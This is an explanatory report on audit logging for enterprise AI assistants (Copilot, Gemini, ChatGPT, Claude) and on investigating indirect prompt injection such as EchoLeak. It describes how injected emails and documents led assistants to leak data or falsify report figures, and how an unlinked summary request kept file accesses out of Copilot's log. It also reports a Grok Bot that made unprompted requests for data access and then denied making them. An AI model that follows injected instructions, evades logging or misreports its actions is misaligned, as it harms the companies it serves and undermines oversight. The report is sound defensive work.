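Records also include a thread identifier, which should let an investigator group prompts by conversation. Microsoft's list of common fields omits it, but administrators can extract it with a query from KQL Search's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

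AccessedResources is the most useful field after a suspected injection. Suppose an employee asked for a summary of her unread mail, and the record lists thirty emails and a contract from SharePoint. A mail summary doesn't need the contract, so the investigator has a lead. But the record has no field for which email led Copilot to the contract, so the investigator has to open all thirty and look for hidden text. The record can also omit the original source of an injection. In Måløy's Word case, the record for the second report would presumably list the infected first report but not the document that infected it.

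The logs may record even less about web pages. The plugin field shows that Copilot used the web, but Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether the record also lists the pages Copilot read.

The model's version is useful to testers as well as investigators, because it shows whether two test runs used the same model.

### What the injection flags prove

The XPIADetected flag shows whether Copilot detected a prompt injection. Copilot should ignore any injection it detects, so a positive flag will often mark an attack that failed. A successful attack is likely to be one that the classifier missed, as it missed EchoLeak, and the record would then show no detection. An investigator can't distinguish that record from one for a harmless email.

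The flag's coverage is also unclear. The audit documentation describes it for any resource Copilot accesses, but Microsoft mentioned only injections in SharePoint files when it announced the flag in Defender. Customers need to know whether it also covers email, because EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks arrived that way. They could test this by emailing a known attack to a test tenant, although a missing flag could also mean that the classifier had failed to recognise the attack.

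Defender automatically raises an alert when an injection attempt comes from a user, session or IP address it already considers risky. That suits an insider trying to jailbreak Copilot or a criminal using a stolen password. The victim of an indirect injection is usually an employee working normally on her own computer, so her session may not look risky. Security teams can also search for the flag themselves, and the KQL Search query covers the previous hour.

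According to TechInformed, Microsoft treats a positive JailbreakDetected flag in its playbook as a sign of a potential jailbreak, not a confirmed one.

The documented fields cover only some of Copilot's protection layers. PolicyDetails can show that a rule stopped Copilot from using a file. No documented field shows that the link filter removed an address, that the browser refused an image, or that code in the sandbox tried to reach the internet. The common actions listed for a resource don't include sending mail either. If Copilot sent an email, the company's ordinary mail logs should show the message, but not that a stranger's text had caused it.

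### Where Microsoft keeps the text

The audit record identifies each prompt and answer but doesn't contain their text. Soto gives two reasons for this design in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Prompts can contain private information that administrators have no need to read, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets from a log that included the text. Soto works for Splunk, which sells log analysis, but both reasons are good.

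Microsoft stores the text in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox. Microsoft says neither the employee nor an administrator can open the folder directly, but compliance administrators can search it with eDiscovery, a tool for collecting evidence in legal and internal investigations. Staff can also see the text in Activity Explorer, part of Microsoft's Purview compliance product, if the right permissions and policies are in place. Lepakshi (2025) recommends Activity Explorer in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* because the table that security teams search in Defender lacks prompts and answers.

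Keyword searches can be misleading because eDiscovery returns only the messages that contain the keyword. An investigator might find Copilot's answer without the question that produced it. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's community site, describes a premium option that adds the rest of the interaction from the twelve hours before and after each match.

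Even then, the investigator doesn't see everything the model read. Microsoft defines the stored prompt as what the employee typed or selected, and the stored answer as text, links and references. These definitions don't include the retrieved emails and files that were also part of the model's input. The investigator has to find the original items, which someone may have edited or deleted since.

Copilot's stored answer could contain the best available evidence of theft. In an attack like EchoLeak, the answer includes the image address that carries the stolen data, so an investigator who has the answer as the model wrote it can read exactly what the attacker tried to take. That evidence may be gone if Microsoft removes suspicious links before storing the answer. Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify whether it does, but a customer can check by asking Copilot in a test tenant for an image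 whose address contains canary data, then reading the stored answer.

### How long the evidence lasts, and what costs extra

Microsoft's standard audit service covers its own Copilots and keeps records for 180 days by default. Customers can keep records longer by buying a more expensive licence or by exporting them.

Half a year of records is short given how long vendors take to fix these flaws. Måløy published his Word attack 144 days after reporting it. A customer who learned of it that day and had 180 days of records could look back only 36 days before Måløy's report, even if the flaw was much older. When EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025, 180 days of records would have reached back to mid-December 2024, a few weeks before Aim Labs reported it.

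The customer's retention policy determines how long the prompts and answers last. Under a delete-only policy, a chat that the employee deletes from Copilot moves to another hidden folder for at least a day, and Microsoft typically erases it within a week after that. She might delete a chat just because the answer looked broken, and it could be gone about eight days later. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends permanent deletion, so placing one should be among the first steps of an investigation.

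The hold doesn't cover everything Copilot stores. Copilot Pages, documents that users create and edit with Copilot, are in SharePoint and need a separate hold. Copilot's memories are stored in the mailbox as contact cards, but davidrobbins writes that holds and retention policies don't apply to them. A memory stays until the user or an administrator deletes it, even if the conversation it came from is gone.

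If an attacker plants a memory and an employee deletes it, investigators may have no copy to examine. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed retention for Copilot memories as "in development". The planned feature would preserve earlier versions so that an administrator could see how a memory had changed.

Customers get the basic Copilot records at no extra charge, but a full investigation needs more. The playbook relies on Purview, two Defender products and Sentinel, Microsoft's service for collecting and analysing security logs. Microsoft notes that importing Copilot records into Sentinel costs extra and that only a global or security administrator can turn on the connection. Soto adds that Microsoft's tool for monitoring prompts and answers needs paid capacity in Azure and can be expensive. A small company may therefore have the records but lack the tools or staff time to read them.

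### Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

Google's administrator console logs how employees use Gemini in Workspace, including which app and feature they used. Administrators can search the text of conversations in the standalone Gemini app with Google Vault, an archiving tool. Customers should ask Google whether Vault also covers the Gemini panels inside Gmail and Docs, where an injected email is likely to reach the assistant.

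In 2024, OpenAI introduced a Compliance API (an interface for other programs) for ChatGPT Enterprise. It lets a company export time-stamped conversations and uploaded files to its own archive or monitoring tools. Anthropic introduced a Compliance API for Claude Enterprise in 2025, which provides usage data and customer content. Both APIs give a company's software direct access to conversation text, which Microsoft does not include in the Copilot audit log.

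A product's logs may not cover its agent features, so customers need to check these separately. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, and warned that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork's activity. Companies should ask whether this is still the case before they let Cowork read company mail.

Microsoft customers can also bring records from some of these products into Purview. Its retention policies can cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT and Google Gemini if the customer has set up a collection policy that captures the content. Microsoft charges extra for audit records from other companies' AI applications, based on the number of records collected, and keeps them for 180 days.

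When an outside assistant reads company mail, the assistant's provider has the conversation, and the mail provider may have a record of the messages the assistant's app requested. An investigator has to match the two by time and account.

In the table below, "unclear" marks a point that Microsoft's documentation leaves open. "Ask" marks a point that a customer should confirm with the vendor, but doesn't indicate whether the vendor has documented it.

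| Question | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Workspace | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which text carried the instruction? | Among the accessed items, flagged only if detected; unclear whether the flag covers email | Ask | Conversation text is available; ask about text from connected mail | Conversation text is available; ask about text from connected mail |
| What did the assistant read? | Listed by item; unclear for web pages | Ask whether the log names each item | Uploaded files; ask about connected mail and files | Ask about connected mail and files |
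| What did it do? | Items read, created or modified, and plugins in use | App and feature used; ask about individual actions | Ask about tool calls | Ask about tool calls; Cowork not covered at launch |
| What left the organisation? | No documented field; the stored answer may help | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Which protection noticed? | Injection and jailbreak flags, policy blocks; no documented field for links, images or the sandbox | Users see some warnings; ask what administrators see | Ask | Ask |

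### The files missing from Copilot's log in 2025

For part of 2024 and 2025, Copilot's list of accessed files was unreliable. Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio describes the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. On 4 July 2025, while testing a Pistachio feature that used the audit log, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file and the log did not record the access. He then found that he could cause this with any file by asking Copilot for a summary without a link to the file.

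Korman was mainly concerned about an employee reading confidential files unnoticed before leaving for a competitor. But an injection also consists of instructions to Copilot, so an attacker could presumably have included the same request. EchoLeak's email included a similar one, though only to keep the victim from noticing. Korman tested files, so it is unclear whether the request would also have removed an email from the record.

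The flaw suggests that Microsoft was taking the log's list of accessed files from the references in Copilot's answer, not from the files Copilot had retrieved. If so, anyone who could influence the answer could also influence the log. Microsoft hasn't published an explanation that would confirm this.

Korman reported the flaw at once. Three days later, Microsoft changed the status of his report to "reproducing", and by 10 July Copilot was behaving differently. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

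Korman's account is the only source for Microsoft's position. He says the company first told him that it issues CVE numbers only when customers have to take action, which wasn't necessary here because the fix reached them automatically. After he pointed out that this was not Microsoft's published policy, the company gave a different reason, which was that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers.

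Not issuing a CVE number is easier to defend than telling customers nothing. Customers had no software to update, but some had records they now needed to treat with caution. A hospital or bank might rely on those records to show who had opened a patient's or client's file. A company in a lawsuit might submit them as evidence that someone had not opened a file.

Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes one test in which the fix worked. The tester asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and the audit record now named the files Copilot had used. The records in the user's mailbox also listed them. One prompt can't show that the fix works for every wording, but customers can easily repeat the test with others.

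A fix to logging doesn't restore entries missing from old records, and neither Korman nor Office 365 IT Pros mentions any attempt by Microsoft to restore them. Because entries could go missing by chance, any company that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may have incomplete records, even if none of its employees knew how to cause the gap. If Bargury found the same flaw, the affected period is at least a year.

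At the default retention of 180 days, the last affected records expired in February 2026. The problem remains for companies that exported their logs or paid to keep them longer, often because regulators require it. If such a company also kept the text of prompts and answers, it could compare that text with the Copilot records from that period that list no files. An answer that summarises a contract when its record lists no files would reveal a missing entry.

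### Requests that only a gateway recorded

Korman's records omitted files, and in November 2026 another company, NewCore, reported an assistant whose platform recorded none of its background requests. NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) concerns Grok Bot, a set of AI assistants that companies can connect to their mail, calendars and code. NewCore sells a gateway that sits between such assistants and a company's applications, records every request, and can hold a request until a person approves it.

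Over five days, two Grok Bots on NewCore employees' accounts made 31 requests to services including Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub while nobody was talking to the bots. NewCore's gateway held the requests for approval, which nobody gave, and none reached the data. NewCore says its gateway had the only record of the requests. They did not appear in the chat history, and the platform offered no log of its background activity.

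When an employee asked one of the bots what it had done, it said it had made no requests. NewCore's likely explanation, reported in SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, is that the model couldn't see the background activity in its own history. An investigator therefore can't rely on an assistant's account of its own actions, even when there is no reason to suspect deception.

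The requests did not involve prompt injection, and NewCore found no software vulnerability. The case is still relevant because an assistant that checks mail in the background could read an attacker's instructions when no user is there to notice. Without a record of background activity, an investigator would have no conversation to start from.

NewCore sells the control point it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its claim to have the only record is also weaker than it sounds. The gateway stopped the requests before they reached Google or Slack, so those services had nothing to log. Without the gateway, the requests would have gone through, and the services' own logs might have recorded them. NewCore doesn't mention testing this in its announcement.

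Press reports also made the bot sound more disobedient than the evidence shows. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that the bots continued after being told to stop. In SocialMag's more detailed account, an employee declined four offers of recurring tasks, such as a morning summary, and the bot replied that it would not set them up. The background checks were a separate feature that stayed on after the employee declined the tasks.

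xAI's side of the story comes mostly through NewCore, which says that xAI's support team confirmed the checks were a built-in feature that nobody could turn off. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, citing Ars Technica, reports that NewCore contacted support on 4 November and that a setting to disable the checks appeared eight days later. The company didn't answer Ars Technica's questions. The checks remain on by default.

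xAI does advertise the general behaviour. Its launch page promises bots that become "more proactive, picking up work before you need to ask". NewCore's complaint is that the documentation mentioned check-ins without explaining that they involved access to company data. That complaint seems fair if NewCore has described the documentation correctly, and it would hold even if other logs had recorded the requests.

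### Reconstructing an attack

If an attack like EchoLeak happened today, an employee might tell her security team the same afternoon that Copilot had shown her a broken image. An investigator would search the audit log for her account and find the Copilot record for that time, which would list the emails and files Copilot had accessed. The investigator would then place a hold on the employee's mailbox, retrieve her question and Copilot's answer, and read the listed emails for hidden instructions. If the answer still contained an image address with company data in it, the investigator would know what the attacker had tried to take.

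She would have more trouble proving that the data left. The company's network logs might show that the employee's browser requested the image, but in EchoLeak that request went to Microsoft Teams, as thousands of legitimate requests do. In ReLeak's second and third chains, the data left from Microsoft's servers without crossing the company's network, so only Microsoft could tell whether it had gone.

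If the employee hadn't reported anything, the investigator might never have started. Microsoft's playbook suggests checking accounts with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but EchoLeak needed only one ordinary question. Without a flag, the best remaining clue would be a file that didn't fit the question, and someone would have to compare the audit record with text stored in a different system to notice it.

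The list of accessed items can still help a company narrow down what may have been exposed in an incident it knows about. If Copilot read three files and twelve emails for that answer, the company can treat them all as exposed and decide whom to notify, even if it can't prove that any of them left its systems. This works only if the list is complete, which customers wrongly assumed until August 2025.

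## Which logs and audit interfaces should customers and outside reviewers get?

An investigator can trace a suspicious answer to its cause only if the software around the model records each step as it happens. Copilot's log is a reasonable starting point, since it already lists the items it accessed and the model's version. Customers and outside reviewers also need ways to test the log and the protections without waiting for an attack.

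### A record of every step

A useful log would record each search, model call, tool call, protection check, outbound request and approval as a separate event. Every event would include the time, the user, a session number and the number of the event that led to it. The log would also show whether a person or a background schedule started the session, since some assistants, such as Grok Bot, act unprompted.

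The table lists the other fields. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code.

| Field | Contents | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved item | Identifier, author, entry channel, trust status, the sources it was made from, and a hash of the text the model received | To find the text that carried the instruction, and to tell whether anyone has edited it since |
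| Model input | Every item in the model's input at each call | To narrow down which item could have influenced an action |
| Tool call | The tool, its full arguments and its result | To see what the assistant tried to do, such as search for a word the user never mentioned |
| Layer verdict | Whether each protection layer allowed, changed or blocked the item, or did not run | To learn which layer failed or was missing |
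| Outbound request | Full address, final destination, amount of data, and whether a layer blocked it | To establish whether data left |
| Approval | Who decided, when, and exactly what the dialogue box displayed | To learn what the user agreed to |
| Output | Each item created or changed, with its hash and sources | To find later documents that may contain the same instruction |
| Versions | Model, classifier, system prompt and settings | To compare the incident with earlier tests |

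An output has to inherit the trust status of its sources. If an assistant drafts a report from six files and one came from a supplier, the report's record should list all six and mark the report as partly external. After a year, much of a company's storage might have that mark. That would be a serious problem for a rule that blocks untrusted text, but not for a log, where the mark only shows a document's origin.

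The model-input field addresses a gap in Copilot's current log. Suppose Copilot read thirty emails and then opened a contract nobody had asked about. If the field shows that only four of those emails were in the model's input when it searched for the contract, an investigator can start with those four.

The logs need to record "did not run" as a separate verdict because Microsoft says its classifiers may not be available in every Copilot scenario. Otherwise, an investigator can't distinguish an item that passed from one the classifier never checked.

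Outbound requests are the hardest to record. Browsers can report requests that a content security policy blocks, but EchoLeak and SearchLeak used requests that the policy allowed, and a Microsoft server then forwarded the data. Only that server could have recorded the final destination. Teams and Bing would therefore have to log the addresses they fetch, and each request would have to carry the Copilot session number. Any file Copilot creates would also have to carry that number, because ReLeak's second chain sent data out minutes after the conversation ended.

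### Existing formats

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. It represents a request as a tree of timed steps, called spans, which suits an assistant that searches, calls a model and then calls a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's version, the conversation, the model and the data source. Recording message text is opt-in, so by default a developer gets the structure of a session without its contents.

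These fields don't appear to include trust status, approvals or the verdicts of protection layers. TinyFish argues that the format suits a developer tracing a failed run, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints. OpenTelemetry does have a field for evaluation results, with labels such as "pass" and "fail". A vendor could put a classifier's verdict there, although other labels, such as "relevant" and "correct", suggest the field was meant for grading answers.

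The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI fields in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved these fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events that lets a security team search records from different vendors' products together, as VentureBeat explains. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI operations, including the model, token counts and conversation roles. An unofficial guide by lmodel shows that these fields can be attached to several existing event types, such as API calls.

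OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* converts an agent's tool calls into OCSF events, but puts the arguments in "unmapped", a section for data that has no standard field. A security team could store these events easily but would need custom searches to find, say, every email an assistant sent to a new address. The examples use OCSF 1.0.0, so a conversion to a newer version might fit better.

OWASP's examples also include a "reasoning" field for the agent's stated reason for acting. Investigators should treat that text as a lead to check against other evidence, because an injected instruction can change the model's explanation as well as its action.

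An office suite could record all the steps in OpenTelemetry's tree structure and export the security events in OCSF, with extra fields for trust, verdicts and approvals. Vendors needn't wait for either project to standardise those fields, since they can rename them later. If they do wait, they won't be able to recover verdicts that went unrecorded in the meantime.

### Making the log trustworthy

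The model shouldn't write the log or decide what goes into it. In the 2025 audit-log gap, a user could keep a file out of Copilot's record by asking for a summary without a link. To prevent this, the search service should record what it returns, the program that runs tools should record the calls, and the approval dialogue should record what it displayed. Microsoft applied similar reasoning to the memory of AI assistants in a June 2026 post, quoted by The Hacker News, which said, "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

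To keep the record complete, each component should log an action before taking it. For example, the search service would log an email before passing it to the model. If the log is unavailable, the assistant would stop or continue with fewer abilities, such as without reading outside mail. Administrators could be allowed to keep the assistant fully running, as some customers would prefer, but the log should then show when recording stopped and resumed.

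A hash chain protects the entries against later changes. The hash of each entry is computed from the entry's text and the previous hash:

*hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)*

Changing entry 50 in a hash-chained log changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the vendor should send the latest hash to the customer every hour. If the vendor or an intruder later rewrites entries covered by that hash, the log will no longer match the customer's copy of the hash. The chain can't reveal an event that was never recorded.

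A customer can look for missing events by performing known actions and checking whether each one appears in the log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test. In August 2025, Datadog created a custom assistant in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and performed actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. It waited 24 hours for delayed entries, then searched the audit log and found four types of event missing: changes to the assistant's sign-in requirement, changes to its conversation logging, sharing, and publishing.

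Together, the four gaps would have let an employee with editing rights remove the sign-in requirement, switch off conversation logging, publish the assistant and then extract its data as an anonymous outsider, all without leaving a record. Changes to the logging settings should therefore be recorded in a log that the person making them can't switch off.

Microsoft fixed the logging, and in October Datadog confirmed that all four events appeared. In November two of them were missing again. One of the two reappeared intermittently in January 2026, and in March Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells log monitoring, but others can easily repeat its method. Customers should keep checking their logs after a fix, because events can go missing again.

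The 3/*n* rule for attacks also applies here. If a customer plants 300 independent accesses and finds all of them in the log, the 95% upper bound on the share of missing entries is about 1%. Sixty accesses a week would give a 95% chance of catching a random fault that drops one entry in twenty. But the 2025 gap depended on wording, so 300 copies of one prompt could all have missed it. The planted accesses should vary by app, item type and phrasing, and some of the prompts should ask the assistant not to cite its sources.

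### Test tenants, test strings and replay

A test tenant is useful only if it has the same protections as the customer's working tenant. The vendor could compute a hash of each tenant's protection settings and versions and include it in every log event. A customer or reviewer could then compare the two tenants' hashes without seeing the settings.

Office suites also need an equivalent of the antivirus industry's harmless test file. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* offers a file of 68 ordinary characters. Any antivirus product that supports the test should report a file that begins with those characters, so an administrator can check that scanning is on without handling real malware.

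A similar string for office assistants would help customers interpret a missing injection flag. If every classifier had to recognise the string, a missing flag would mean that the classifier hadn't checked the email or that its verdict hadn't reached the log, rather than that it had failed to spot the attack. Customers could place the string in emails, attachments, invitations and shared files to find out which of these are covered.

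Each test string should name the layer it is meant for, because the mail filter might otherwise quarantine it before any later layer receives it. Each string should also contain a code that the customer generates for its own tenant, because a prankster could otherwise set off thousands of false alarms by putting the public string in ordinary mail.

A successful result would show only that the layer is on and connected to the log. Vendors would program their classifiers to recognise the string, so the test would not measure how well the classifiers detect real attacks.

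Testing the model requires a harmless instruction that it might obey. Eye Security did something similar with Confluence, a program for shared company documents. It configured Confluence to add an instruction to exported documents, telling AI assistants to display a warning about sensitive data. Weeks later, a colleague asked an approved assistant to summarise a six-page export, and the warning appeared above the answer. Eye Security meant the warning to protect its data, but the result also showed that the assistant followed instructions in a document.

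Replay would let a reviewer run a recorded session again on a new version of the assistant. The vendor would supply the same user request and retrieved text, and simulate the tools so that no email goes out. Because a model's behaviour varies, the reviewer should run each session several times. The reviewer should also test reworded versions of the attack, since Microsoft's first fix for Måløy's Word attack blocked only his original wording.

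Replay can also help identify which text caused an action. Suppose the assistant opens the contract in nine of ten runs with all thirty emails, but in none of ten runs with one particular email removed. That email is very probably the cause. The log alone could show only that the email was in the model's input.

### Notice of changes

*A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that Microsoft updates its cloud services continuously. Copilot's log shows the model's version only after someone has used it.

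Vendors should publish a machine-readable list of changes to the model, classifier, link rules and approval steps. Each entry would give the date, the affected apps and the new version number. For planned changes, customers should get advance notice and a test tenant with the new version, so they can rerun their fixed set of attacks. An urgent fix shouldn't wait for advance notice or customer testing, but notice could follow the same day. The notice needn't describe the attack that prompted the fix.

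### What Microsoft discloses about flaws it has fixed

Until 2024, cloud providers generally didn't disclose flaws they had fixed on their own servers if customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to act. Microsoft marks whether each flaw requires customer action, so customers can filter out those that don't. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose information. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists it as critical, with a score of 9.3 and a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services.

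Since September 2026, Microsoft has also published a statement for every CVE number it assigns, in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format, which security software can read automatically (*Toward greater transparency*, 2026). This makes disclosed flaws easier to manage but doesn't cover flaws without a CVE number.

Microsoft rated both the missing Copilot log entries and the missing Copilot Studio events "important", which is below "critical". Neither flaw appears to have a CVE number. Microsoft classifies flaws in online services partly by the data they expose. A missing log entry exposes no data by itself, so the severity scale may underrate the harm to a company that relies on the log as evidence.

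The CVE programme's rules, as Microsoft quotes them, give a second reason to disclose. A vendor should assign a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm or "requires action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier". Microsoft is a CNA, an organisation that may assign CVE numbers. Korman of Pistachio argues that Microsoft should apply this test to each flaw rather than decide by severity rating alone. He is right about the logging gap, because a hospital with incomplete access records has to assess its own risk and can't do so if nobody tells it about the gap. But the rule uses the word "should", so Microsoft can depart from it.

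Microsoft's *Security Update Guide FAQs* commits the company to more than its CVE policy does. According to the FAQ, Microsoft sends a notification whenever there is "material information that affects customers' security", and may use a blog post or an advisory when no update is needed. Microsoft's decision in 2025 to tell customers nothing about the Copilot gap is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless the company judged that months of unreliable records were not material.

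A better rule would require vendors to notify customers whenever a documented log or protection has failed to work as described, whatever the failure's severity rating. The notice would state the affected dates and products, whether the customer's tenant was affected, and whether the vendor can restore missing log entries. Microsoft has the means to send such notices, since it already tells Azure customers about vulnerabilities through Azure Service Health and sends Microsoft 365 administrators notices about new features.

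### Who should get what

| Who | What they get | What they don't get | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer administrators | The event record for their own tenant, test strings, replay, and notices of changes and defects. Message text opens only for a named investigation. | Classifier scores and other customers' data | They investigate incidents and choose settings, and can do most of this without reading colleagues' conversations |
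| Outside reviewers under contract | All events and classifier scores in a test tenant, layers they can switch off, replay, the design, and the vendor's internal test results | Customers' data, unless a customer invites them to investigate | They have to explain why attacks fail, and their contracts can bind them to confidentiality |
| The public | The list of protection layers and the apps they cover, dates of changes, defect notices after a fix, and test results with the number of attempts | Working attacks, classifier scores and event records | Buyers need to compare products before they sign, and small companies can't hire reviewers |

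Administrators should also be able to give an outside reviewer temporary access to their company's logs, because a company that suspects an attack may not have anyone who can interpret them.

### An invented incident

Måløy argues, according to The Hacker News, that manipulation like his Word attack is hard to trace because the original document is absent from the second session. Word can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings for one draft, so there may be many sources to check.

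On 7 April, Dana, an analyst at a manufacturer, asks her assistant to draft the first-quarter report. It finds six files, including a market analysis from a steel supplier. The analysis contains a hidden instruction to reduce material costs by 20% and to copy the instruction itself into the report. Material costs are €4.0 million in the accounts but €3.2 million in the draft.

On 6 July, her colleague Omar attaches that report and the new accounts, and asks for the second-quarter version. The accounts give €4.5 million, but the new draft gives €3.6 million. The finance director notices the mismatch three days later.

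| Question | Field | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the figure change? | Retrieved item, tool call | The accounts Omar's assistant read contained €4.5 million, and the text it wrote to the new file contained €3.6 million |
| Where did the instruction come from? | Sources of the retrieved item | Omar's assistant read the first-quarter report, which Dana's assistant made from six files, one of them external |
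| Did a protection layer notice? | Layer verdict | The classifier allowed the supplier's file in April and did not run on the internal report in July |
| Did anyone approve the change? | Approval | Dana approved saving the report, but the dialogue box displayed only the file's name |
| Did the assistant send data out? | Outbound request | No event in either session shows data leaving |
| Which other documents might be affected? | Output | A budget and a board presentation also used the first-quarter report |
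| Does the attack still work? | Versions, then replay | The company has a newer model, so the investigator has to test it |

The investigator replays Dana's session. The draft contains the wrong figure in eight of ten runs with the supplier's file, and in none of ten runs without it. She can now remove the hidden text, correct the reports and check the budget and the presentation.

She still doesn't know who wrote the instruction. The supplier may be another victim whose assistant copied it from somewhere else. She also couldn't have traced the instruction this far if Omar had pasted the old report into a blank document by hand, because the new file would have had no recorded source. But once she knows the wording, she can search for it in other files.

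### Privacy

The logs would record in detail how employees work. Even without message text, they would show that someone asked about parental leave or opened a colleague's complaint. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

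Vendors can reduce the intrusion by storing message text and tool arguments separately from the other fields and encrypting both. Two people, such as a security manager and a data-protection officer, would have to approve access for a named incident, and the log would record their approval. Company rules should forbid managers from using the log to judge performance.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the vendor can keep personal content outside it and record only a hash of that content, made with a secret key. The vendor can then delete the content and its key without breaking the chain.

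No retention period for the text can satisfy both an investigator who wants old conversations and an employee who wants them deleted for privacy. Investigators may need old conversations because some flaws become public many months after the first possible attack. A company could keep the text for 90 days and the other fields for a year, which would preserve the record of sources but lose some of the evidence.

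### Attackers who read the verdicts

An attacker can buy the same product, send attacks to her own tenant and see which layer stopped each one. This feedback would help her, although some participants in the mail contest needed hundreds of attempts even with such feedback.

Copilot's log already shows every customer when Microsoft has detected an injection, so Microsoft has accepted some of this risk. The remaining risk is greatest for classifier scores, because a score shows whether a change brought the attack closer to success. Vendors should give scores only to contracted reviewers. They could also delay detailed verdicts by a day for new or unverified tenants, while still sending an immediate alert when a layer blocks an attack.

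Deep and colleagues' attacker needed 39 to 277 rounds of revision to cause a critical leak, which would take about six weeks to nine months at one round a day. In practice the delay would help less, because she can still see the assistant's answers and whether her own server has received data, and she could open many accounts. The objection justifies withholding scores, but is a poor reason to hide from a company which layer failed when its own employees were attacked.

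### Trade secrets

The event record can omit system prompts, classifiers and detection rules, which vendors may object to revealing. A version number or hash shows that a classifier has changed without showing how it works, and a verdict reveals only the decision.

Outside reviewers need to see more than customers do, and they can read code and settings on the vendor's own systems under a confidentiality agreement. That agreement shouldn't stop them from publishing which of the vendor's claims failed. Vendors can reasonably keep classifier training data and detection thresholds secret, but not the list of approved addresses, which every user's browser already receives.

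### Volume and cost

If 5,000 employees each make 20 requests a day and each request produces 15 one-kilobyte log events, the logs grow by 1.5 gigabytes a day. At an illustrative $5 per gigabyte, the company would pay about $1,900 for 250 working days. Storing 50 kilobytes of retrieved text with each request would add five gigabytes a day and bring the total to about $8,100. The vendor could reduce this cost by storing each email once and referring to it by its hash.

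Agents that work for hours would produce far more events. SC Media reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recovered about 17,600 agent actions from a single intrusion in 2026. Nobody will read that many records line by line, so the vendor should offer a filter for sessions in which untrusted text entered the model's input before the assistant sent something out or changed a file.

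Extra defect notices could also get lost among the many that administrators already receive. iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* (2026) reports 1,417 CVEs in Microsoft's October release, up from 180 a year earlier. Microsoft has proposed grouping flaws that require an analyst to answer the same question about a customer's systems, so that the analyst can answer it once for the whole group. Notices about logs could be grouped similarly, with each affected tenant receiving one message that lists the dates to check.

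Storage is cheap, so its cost is a weak reason not to keep the record. The time analysts need to review it is a stronger objection, especially for a company with one part-time administrator. Such a company would depend on the vendor to run the filter and send an alert, even though the vendor's own protection may have failed.
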